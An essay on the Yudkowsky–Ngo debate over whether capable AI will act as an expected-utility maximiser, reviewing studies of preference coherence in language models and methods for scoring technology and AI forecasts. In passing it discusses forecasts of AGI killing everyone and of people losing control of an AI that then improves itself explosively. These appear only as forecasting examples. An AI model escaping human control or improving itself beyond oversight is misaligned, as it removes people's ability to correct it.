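Near the end of the conversation, Yudkowsky complained that people demand predictions selectively. Ngo had brought up a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano on how fast AI would advance. Yudkowsky said much of the essay explains why its theories shouldn't be expected to fit even the known pace of human evolution, and he asked whether Ngo had objected to that. This is a fair complaint about Ngo's consistency. But if Christiano's theories fail the same test, people should trust them less too, and their failure wouldn't support expected utility theory.

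### What a successful prediction is worth

Likelihood ratios can compare the two positions. A likelihood ratio is the probability of what happened under one theory, divided by its probability under a rival theory. Multiplying the old odds on the first theory by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a theory has a 20% chance of being right and its only rival has the other 80%.

| | Obvious prediction | Surprising prediction |
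|---|---|---|
| Probability according to the theory | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability according to the rival | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio if it comes true | 1.1 | 12 |
| Theory's chance of being right afterwards | 22% | 75% |
| Likelihood ratio if it fails | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Theory's chance of being right afterwards | 11% | 10% |

The prediction that people want some things more than others is obvious, because nearly every theory of the mind implies it. About 21 such successes would provide as much evidence as one surprising success. But their likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if the successes are independent, and a rival theory that explains why people want money will usually also explain why they look for ways around a regulation. So even if everyday life supplies thousands of these successes, as Yudkowsky could say, they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

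The calculation doesn't include the date of the evidence, so a fact known for a century shifts the odds as much as a new one with the same two probabilities. Yudkowsky was therefore right that known facts count. Ngo worries about where the 0.9 comes from. Someone who already knows the answer may believe that the theory gave it a probability of 0.9 when a careful derivation would have given 0.5. The correct ratio is then 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, so a fact that seems to support the theory is actually evidence against it. Writing down the probability before learning the answer prevents this mistake.

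### Novel facts and old evidence

Philosophers of science had already argued about this for decades. Around 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed that a research programme makes progress only if it predicts novel facts and some of those predictions succeed. It degenerates if its supporters only adjust it to fit what others discover. One of his examples of success was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to forecast the return of a comet, which reappeared in 1758, after Halley's death.

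But a strict rule about dates would exclude some of the best evidence in science. Mercury's orbit rotates about 43 seconds of arc a century faster than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers had known of this discrepancy since 1859, yet it still counted heavily in Einstein's favour when he derived it from general relativity in 1915. In 1973 Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, therefore suggested that a fact can be novel for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory.

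Human behaviour is weak evidence for expected utility theory by Zahar's standard. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, wanted to describe rational economic choices, so it isn't surprising that it fits some of what people do. Natural selection is a fairer test because they didn't have it in mind. But as Altair pointed out about optimisation power, natural selection doesn't choose between gambles, which are what the theory is about.

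In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour described a related puzzle, the problem of old evidence. If a scientist is already certain of a fact E, then E has a probability of 1 with or without the theory T, and Bayes' rule gives

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E) = P(T).

Taken literally, this means that a known fact can never support a theory, which is absurd in the case of Mercury. A common solution is to ask how likely the fact would have seemed to somebody who didn't know it. Yudkowsky was doing something similar when he imagined organisms that wanted to roll down hills. But nobody can check such an estimate, which is why Ngo wanted predictions.

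Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that predictions are valuable largely because they protect against overfitting, which means adjusting a model so closely to known data that it captures the noise as well as the pattern. Statisticians have other protections, such as the Akaike information criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. If a curve with five parameters scores 2 points more than a straight line with two parameters before the subtraction, it scores 1 point less afterwards, so the line will probably predict new data better. When outsiders can see that a modeller has made such a correction, they have less need to wait for a successful prediction.

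The core of expected utility theory is simple, as Yudkowsky emphasised, but applying it to an agent also requires a utility function, which can have a separate adjustable number for every outcome. Ngo asked about an agent whose sense of honour leads it to turn down money. An observer can explain the refusal by giving honour a high utility, and could have explained the opposite choice by giving it a low one. To guard against this overfitting, the observer can infer the agent's preferences from some choices and then predict others, as Yudkowsky had told Hanson in 2008.

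In a later comment, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo had confused two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity needed evidence that the planets moved as his equations described, but it would have been strange to ask him for proof that calculus was powerful enough to describe them. This distinction makes the disagreement much narrower, because the mathematics of expected utility is not in dispute. Only the claim that a capable AI will behave approximately as the mathematics describes needs evidence.

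### A proposed test on bacteria

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, offered a prediction of the kind Ngo wanted. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and also turn B back into A. If the first reaction uses fuel and the second recovers none of it, running both at once wastes fuel. Wentworth therefore predicted that the bacterium would suppress one of the reactions, depending on which substance was more abundant.

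He expressed this by giving each substance a value v. The cell should run a reaction only if the products are worth at least as much as the ingredients. Running both reactions would require

v(A) + v(fuel) ≤ v(B) and v(B) ≤ v(A),

which is impossible if fuel has any value. Wentworth called this simple case obvious, and biochemists already knew that cells usually avoid such "futile cycles". His prediction for the whole network of reactions is riskier, because one set of values has to fit all of them at once. He said he had seen no experimental results on whether it holds.

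Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, biologists would most likely find that the cell was using the resources for something useful they hadn't understood. A reader objected that a failed prediction would then not count against the theory. Wentworth answered that it would count heavily against the theory if biologists investigated and found no such use.

Astronomy has examples of both results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. He later explained Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. So Wentworth's answer is reasonable, but astronomers kept Newton's theory for more than 50 years after Le Verrier reported the problem with Mercury. Biologists could also keep suggesting new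 purposes for a wasteful reaction, so they would need to decide beforehand how long to look. Even a success would be evidence about organisms that natural selection has refined for billions of years, which may be a poor guide to AI.

### Whether AI has to fit the theory

Yudkowsky made one advance prediction about AI in the conversation. He said that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many new problems, it will tend to assign weights to features of outcomes and to possible courses of events. He also said that, by default, it will roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

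In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) had already argued that advanced AI need not work this way. He regards the rational agent as an idealised human decision-maker. Researchers who use the concept leave out human values and limitations, but they still assume that an AI will do what a mind does for a person. He expected that AI could instead provide many different services, such as translating texts or designing spacecraft, without any one system pursuing its own goals in the world.

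He also pointed out that the conditions of expected utility theory can be trivially easy to satisfy. An agent satisfies them if it never does anything, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once, because it then can't make inconsistent choices. A translation program could draw on enormous knowledge and still do nothing but translate text.

A group of consistent agents also need not behave like one consistent agent. Suppose three AI services vote on designs A, B and C. From best to worst, the first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. Each ranking is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one.

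Drexler accepted that people could combine services into an agent, and that dangerous agents might emerge by accident. His argument therefore shows that a very capable AI might not fit Yudkowsky's description, but not how often this will happen. It also means that consistency alone is weak evidence of danger, since a system that does nothing is perfectly consistent.

### Utility functions in language models

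Researchers have since tested whether language models have coherent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 23 models and a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, swapping the order to reduce the effect of position. Then they fitted an average utility μ and a spread σ to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

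Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 92% of the time.

The fit used two adjustable numbers for each outcome, about 1,000 in all, so overfitting was a real danger. Mazeika and colleagues checked the fitted utilities against test comparisons and found that accuracy rose with model size. They also looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Random answers would make a quarter of these sets circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were.

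The same team tested the theory's treatment of probability. A 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between the utilities of those two outcomes. More capable models made smaller errors on such gambles. They also made smaller errors when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be an average over the possible candidates, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

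This is the best support so far for Yudkowsky's prediction, and the trend towards greater consistency is what he would expect. How strong the support is depends on the rival explanation. The results are overwhelming evidence against the idea that large models answer at random. But a model that had only learned to reproduce widely shared human opinions would also rank most outcomes consistently, and would do so more consistently as its training improved. Mazeika and colleagues think the models' values go beyond parroting such opinions. If the results had a probability of 0.8 under the rival theory, though, they would belong in the "obvious" column of the table above.

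The sizes of the utilities also seem less stable than their order. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic ran a similar experiment on religions and found that GPT-4o's answers valued one atheist's life at 5.9 Christian lives. The figure fell to 1.4 when the critic reworded each option to state who would die as well as who would be saved. Mazeika has said that a few other phrasings gave results very similar to the original, so the effect may depend on the kind of rewording.

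Expected utility theory needs the sizes of utilities as well as their order. Suppose the best of three outcomes is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0. An agent should prefer the middle outcome to a coin flip between the other two if the middle outcome is worth 6 but not if it is worth 4, even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

### Harder tests of coherence

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences like these extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and used an AI model to write six variations of each, three with less of what made the outcome attractive and three with more. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative.

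Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences passed, even though the models chose the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly. A model could thus choose the better version over the worse one, yet choose the alternative when it was paired with the better version and not when it was paired with the worse one. The table gives the pass rates for models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

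| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge as models become more capable. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model beat the largest one in both columns, but the effect of size is hard to isolate because smaller models often learn from larger ones. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more coherent but GLM-4.5 less so.

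The test is severe, however, because each sequence has six steps. A model with an independent 92% chance of avoiding a reversal at each step would pass only 0.92⁶, or 61%, of the time. The quality of a version also helped predict the models' choices for about 95% of the outcomes. But the test is also lenient, because a model will pass if the variations have no effect on its choices. Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, and its choices changed little on average between the worst and best versions. The results fit the word "roughly" in Yudkowsky's prediction, but they are poor evidence for an exact utility function.

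The failures were concentrated in certain subjects. With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of the time on life and species but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in the text they learned from. The pattern is at least as consistent with models imitating human opinion as with models having stable values of their own.

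The type of question also matters. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes an audit in which six models judged what a person would prefer, given a description of that person's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels. The models' answers about single items persistently disagreed with their answers about pairs, so no one utility function could account for both. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, the results are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

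### From stated preferences to behaviour

A model can also give consistent answers without acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured seven models' preferences over countries, religions, animal species and policies. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. One version of the instructions named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low.

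AI judges compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the instructions in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could detect the difference.

| Version of the instructions | Compared with | How often it produced the better work |
|---|---|---|
| Success funds an outcome the model ranked high | One it ranked low | 51.2% |
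| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at it | 61.2% |
| A plea to do well | No plea | 76.8% |
| Success funds a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes is no better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The study covered 8,400 pairs, so it would probably have detected a large effect. A simple plea improved the work, so the models weren't already doing their best. The harmful causes made it worse, so the models didn't entirely ignore the promised consequences. However, developers may have trained them to avoid helping with such causes, which could affect their work even if they don't weigh outcomes in general.

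This counts against the assumption that a ranking inferred from a model's answers also motivates its work. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction, which was about limited resources and conflicting plans. Many of the low-ranked outcomes involved saving lives, and writing a better essay didn't require the model to give up anything it had ranked highly. An agent that valued both a high-ranked outcome and a low-ranked one could reasonably try equally hard for each.

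A more direct test would give an AI a fixed budget and make it choose between two projects, after researchers had inferred from its earlier choices how much it values each project's success. Suppose success is worth 10 in the first project and has a 30% chance, while in the second it is worth 4 and has a 60% chance. The expected values are 3.0 and 2.4, so the AI should fund the first. If the first project's chance falls to 20%, its expected value falls to 2.0, and the AI should switch to the second. An AI that always chose the project with the more valuable outcome would fund the first both times, and one that always chose the project more likely to succeed would fund the second both times. If consistent switching across many such pairs had a probability of 0.6 under Yudkowsky's theory and 0.05 under the best rival, observing it would multiply the odds of his theory over that rival by 12.

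## How to score forecasts of technology

The budget test could favour one theory by 12 to 1 only because somebody had written down beforehand how likely the result was under each theory. Technology forecasts often lack such probabilities, and many also lack a date. To score a forecast, a judge needs a defined event, a date, a probability, and any conditions under which the forecast applies. Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group reviewed old technology forecasts for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), she similarly warned against vague forecasts that have no date, measurable quantity or testable event.

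### Defining the event

A forecast's score can depend on how the event is defined. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of these problems by 2040. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), sounds similar but requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer was December 2035.

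On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and the proof came as about 17 million lines of code with no paper. So the event in LEAP's question has happened, 14 years before the last deadline, but this proof doesn't meet the terms of the Metaculus question. Someone who gave 90% to the first and 10% to the second for 2026 would have done well on both.

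Even professional question writers can't always make their questions clear. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), expert forecasters reviewed 149 questions that an AI system had written. They accepted 75% and rejected 8% outright as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. An expert also checked 100 of the system's decisions about how questions had turned out and found four errors, including two where the system should have cancelled the question.

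Some events are too broad to observe directly. LEAP defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Nobody will measure all of that, so LEAP asks whether more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

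This makes the question scorable but changes its subject. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that respondents had probably misread another LEAP question of this kind, which mixed beliefs about AI progress with beliefs about the panel's accuracy. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that progress will be rapid. If she expects 90% of the panel to report rapid progress when it happens and 10% to report it when it doesn't, she should predict that 66% of the panel will report it. If she expects 60% and 40% instead, she should predict 54%, even though her belief about AI is the same. The institute corrected the wording of its report but maintained that the main findings stood. titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and adding other questions that can be scored. This seems to me only partly right, because the direct answer still has no score,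 though it does tell readers what the forecaster believes.

### Scores, calibration and baselines

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)².

The logarithmic score is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is measured in bits, as optimisation power is. For both scores, lower is better.

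A forecaster cannot improve her expected Brier or logarithmic score by exaggerating. If she believes an event has probability q but states p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. Her expected logarithmic score is also best when p = q.

Suppose there are 100 questions, 50 about software and 50 about hardware. Of the events they ask about, 25 of the software events and 5 of the hardware events happen.

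| Stated probabilities | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every question | 0.210 | 0.88 |
| 50% for software, 10% for hardware | 0.170 | 0.73 |
| 80% for software, 2% for hardware | 0.218 | 0.96 |

The forecasters in the first two rows are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their probabilities imply. But the one who always says 30% can't tell likely events from unlikely ones, and so scores worse than the other. The forecaster in the last row separates software from hardware but is so overconfident that she scores worse than someone who knows only the overall rate.

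That overall rate is a simple baseline, and other common ones assume that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. A Brier score is hard to judge without a baseline. Here, 0.17 is 19% better than the baseline's 0.21, but on a set of very easy questions the same score could be poor.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when something happens that forecasters thought nearly impossible. In 2022, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. The two groups' Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, which look almost equally bad. Their logarithmic scores are 5.4 and 3.5 bits, a gap that reflects the nearly fourfold difference in the probabilities they gave. The logarithmic score is usually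 more informative for forecasts about rare and important events, but it becomes infinite if even one event given a 0% chance happens.

### Forecasts that only rule things out

A forecaster may have no idea what will happen and still be confident about what won't. To score such a forecast, a judge needs a rival who gave probabilities to all the outcomes. Suppose the rival gave probability q to the excluded outcomes and the forecaster gives them only a small probability e. She has no opinion about the rest, so she keeps the rival's proportions and multiplies each remaining probability by (1 − e)/(1 − q). If the excluded outcomes don't happen, she beats the rival by

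log₂((1 − e)/(1 − q)) bits,

whichever of the other outcomes occurs. If one of the excluded outcomes does happen, she loses by log₂(q/e) bits. With e at 1%:

| Rival's probability for what she excluded | Gain if it doesn't happen (bits) | Loss if it does (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 6.5 |

A forecast that rules out a technology can be scored only relative to someone else's forecast. A patent examiner who rules out a perpetual motion machine scores nothing relative to a physicist who does the same, but scores well relative to an investor who was 90% sure it would work. Anyone who claims credit for ruling something out should therefore name someone who expected the opposite.

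In September 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that his model "mainly rules out" a future in which AI reaches certain levels and stays there for ten years while companies commercialise it widely enough to lift GDP visibly above its trend. In a comment two months later he said he would be very pleasantly surprised by even five such years. Ngo thought a long period like this was quite possible. If Ngo had given it 40% and Yudkowsky 5%, Yudkowsky would score 0.66 bits better than Ngo if it never came and 3 bits worse if it did. But the period begins only when GDP rises above its trend, and nobody said how large a rise would count.

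Yudkowsky also expected GDP to stay on trend until the world ended. World output grew by roughly 3% a year from 2022 to 2025, but a forecaster who simply extended the trend would have predicted the same, so he deserves almost no credit for this success.

### Two remarks from 2021

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky made a remark that people could check much sooner: "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized." On 14 November he added that he had put this incautiously, and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that".

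As it stands, nobody could ever have confirmed the remark, because its success would have left no one to score it. The part about cars is easier to handle. One possible rewriting is:

*By 31 December 2025, at least one company will sell 100,000 or more rides a week to the general public in cars with nobody in the driver's seat.*

A forecast that misses because of regulation should still count as a miss. Yudkowsky thought that people who could build AGI could also build a self-driving car, and that the hard part was getting it approved and deployed in time.

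He gave no probability, but his wording sets an upper limit. If he thought AI would probably kill everyone first, he had to give the cars less than a 50% chance. The table uses one illustrative number for each wording and gives the cars all the remaining probability, which is the most generous reading.

| Wording | Chance that AGI comes first | Chance left for the cars | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
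|---|---|---|---|---|
| "expect" | 80% | 20% | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| "very tentatively guess" | 55% | 45% | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| "not be the least bit surprised" | 30% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The event happened. By spring 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. The original wording therefore scores badly, and the softer versions range from mediocre to good. Yudkowsky changed his mind long before the outcome, as forecasters should, but a fair record would keep both the original and the revised forecast and score each for the period when he held it. His two replacements differ so much that they hardly amount to one forecast.

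The word "commercialized" is also ambiguous. Waymo opened paid driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so on the loosest reading the remark was already wrong when he made it. On a very strict reading, such as a car that anyone can buy and that drives itself everywhere, the question could stay open for years. He was at least right that approval would slow things down. The forecaster in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* expects driverless cars to take over almost completely in the end, but only after companies have dealt with regulations city by city.

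A few minutes later Ngo asked for the most impressive technology that Yudkowsky expected companies to sell before the end. Yudkowsky called this very hard to predict. Pressed for a rough guess, he said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, since nobody would need regulators or large corporations to launch them. This has no date or probability, and "impressively humanlike" could mean almost anything. A scorable version might be:

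*By 31 December 2025, the public will be able to use an animated AI companion, and in a published experiment judges will mistake some publicly available AI for a person at least half the time after five minutes of text chat. Probability: 60%.*

Both parts came true in 2025. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of such chats when the researchers had told it to play a persona. In July, Elon Musk's company xAI added an anime-style companion called Ani to its chatbot Grok. With a probability of 60%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16.

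How much credit Yudkowsky's guess about AI companions deserves depends on what others expected. Against a rival who said 40%, it gains 0.58 bits. But Ngo was surprised because he had expected Yudkowsky to name something more advanced, so he might well have given the companions a higher probability than Yudkowsky did, in which case the guess would have scored worse than Ngo's. LEAP has since asked a better question on the same subject, which a survey can settle: what share of adults will use AI for companionship every day. Experts expected 15% by 2030, about 2.5 times the level when they answered.

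### Hindcasts of cost curves

One rewritten remark is weak evidence about a method. Cost curves provide thousands of cases, because researchers can run hindcasts from any past year in the record. Nagy and colleagues ran them on the same data for 62 technologies that they used to compare Moore's and Wright's laws. They measured each error on a logarithmic scale, so that a forecast of twice the true cost counts the same as a forecast of half. The square root of this error grew by about 0.025 a year. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology has been than from choosing the best law.

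Nagy and colleagues also published a forecast that others could check later. Using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The International Renewable Energy Agency later put the average for large solar plants completed in 2020 at 5.7 cents. Nagy and colleagues estimated that large plants cost two-thirds as much as home systems, which implies about 8.6 cents for a home system, above their best guess for 2020 but within the range.

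Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide such ranges should be. They assume that the logarithm of cost falls by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If the shocks are independent with typical size K, and the forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes, the average squared error after τ years is

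K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. The typical error after 20 years is 10K with five past changes and 6.7K with 16.

They tested the idea on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts, each using only six years of data to look up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to carry over into the next. After they corrected for this, the errors also had the predicted distribution. This is impressive for a model with no information about how the technologies work. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this well.

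The test makes the method look better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no significant improvement over their whole record. One of these was nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

For solar modules, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, they gave a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030. Their formula implies a median of 27 cents for 2024, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.28. By late 2024 Chinese factories were selling modules for about 10 cents, or 7 in 2013 money, which is just inside the range. Extending the trend still did far better than the detailed energy models that governments rely on. Rupert Way and colleagues reported in 2022 that 2,905 projections from such models predicted, on average, that the cost of solar power would fall by 2.6% a year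 between 2010 and 2020. None predicted a fall of more than 6% a year, and the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

Averaging several trend methods wouldn't have improved the forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found that when a forecast from Moore's law misses badly, the one from Wright's law usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Reviews of expert judgement

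Forecasts that rest on opinion are harder to score, because somebody has to decide what the forecaster meant. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of experts judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those for computers and communication.

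If "very likely" means 90% and 45% of the forecasts came true, the Brier score is 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. For the forecasts about computers and communication, the same reading gives 0.17. Kahn and Wiener therefore knew something about computing, but across the whole list their overconfidence hurt their score more than their knowledge helped it.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of past forecasts and found that only the method and the length of time ahead had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Mullins's review, from the same line of work, found that quantitative trends predicted timing better than opinion did. Fye and colleagues also found that events were as likely to arrive earlier than forecast as later, so the planning fallacy is no reason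 to add a few years to every date for a new technology.

### Forecasts about AI

The largest test of judgement about AI so far began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and related technologies. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that forecasters assigned to four AI results that occurred. Three of these results are scores on standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY).

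| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' average logarithmic score is 2.2 bits and the superforecasters' is 3.7. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models produced all four, so much of that ratio comes from counting one surprise four times.

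Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. A general bias against technological progress can't explain both errors. One plausible explanation is that forecasters moved their estimates too far towards a moderate rate of progress, which was too slow for software and too fast for industrial plants.

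Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

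Later forecasts have tended to be too cautious as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

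In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon on METR's measure by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

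The expert panel's answer almost exactly matches the slower of two simple trends. With METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, 1.5 hours grows to 3.4 hours by the end of December, compared with 7.9 hours under the recent doubling time of three and a half months. One measurement accounted for nearly all the growth the panel expected for the year.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months. This record supports listening to them more than many people did, but it covers only one period of rapid progress, when anyone who always forecasts fast progress will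 look accurate.

AI systems are becoming competent forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus tournament that summer. That gap is far too small to be statistically significant, and it is down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI systems could make thousands of forecasts cheaply, which would help with the shortage of scored cases, but long-range forecasts still couldn't be scored until their outcomes were known.

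### Long-range and conditional forecasts

Small samples make calibration hard to judge. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events an 80% chance will see six or fewer of them happen about 12% of the time. With 100 such events, she will see 70 or fewer happen only about 1% of the time. Hardly anyone has made 100 forecasts about technology 20 years ahead and seen the results. Forecasts about AI also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

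In the 2022 tournament, accuracy over a few years didn't help identify whose views about the distant future to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters didn't tend to rate those risks higher or lower than others did. This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range, because nobody knows yet which long-range beliefs are right.

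Cost curves suggest that forecasting skill should carry over to longer periods if the same process keeps producing the changes. Under that condition, a model that describes solar prices well over five years can also give sensible ranges for 20. Yudkowsky forecast that the process would change once AI took over the research. If he is right, a good record before the change may be weak evidence of accuracy after it. A better test would compare forecasters on questions about the change, such as how much research speeds up as AI does more of it.

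A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that people will lose control of a very capable AI, and a 90% chance that, if they do, it will improve itself explosively. These forecasts imply an 18% chance of both events, a 2% chance of loss of control without explosive improvement, and an 80% chance that people keep control. If people keep control, the logarithmic score is −log₂(0.8), or 0.32 bits. The score would be the same if the conditional forecast had been 1% instead of 90%. The claim that Yudkowsky considered most important in 2021 is also conditional, so it can't affect his score unless its condition is met.

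Forecast dates can be conditional too, applying only if the event happens. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do agree by then. Someone who held both views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, though readers could easily take the median date to mean a 50% chance.

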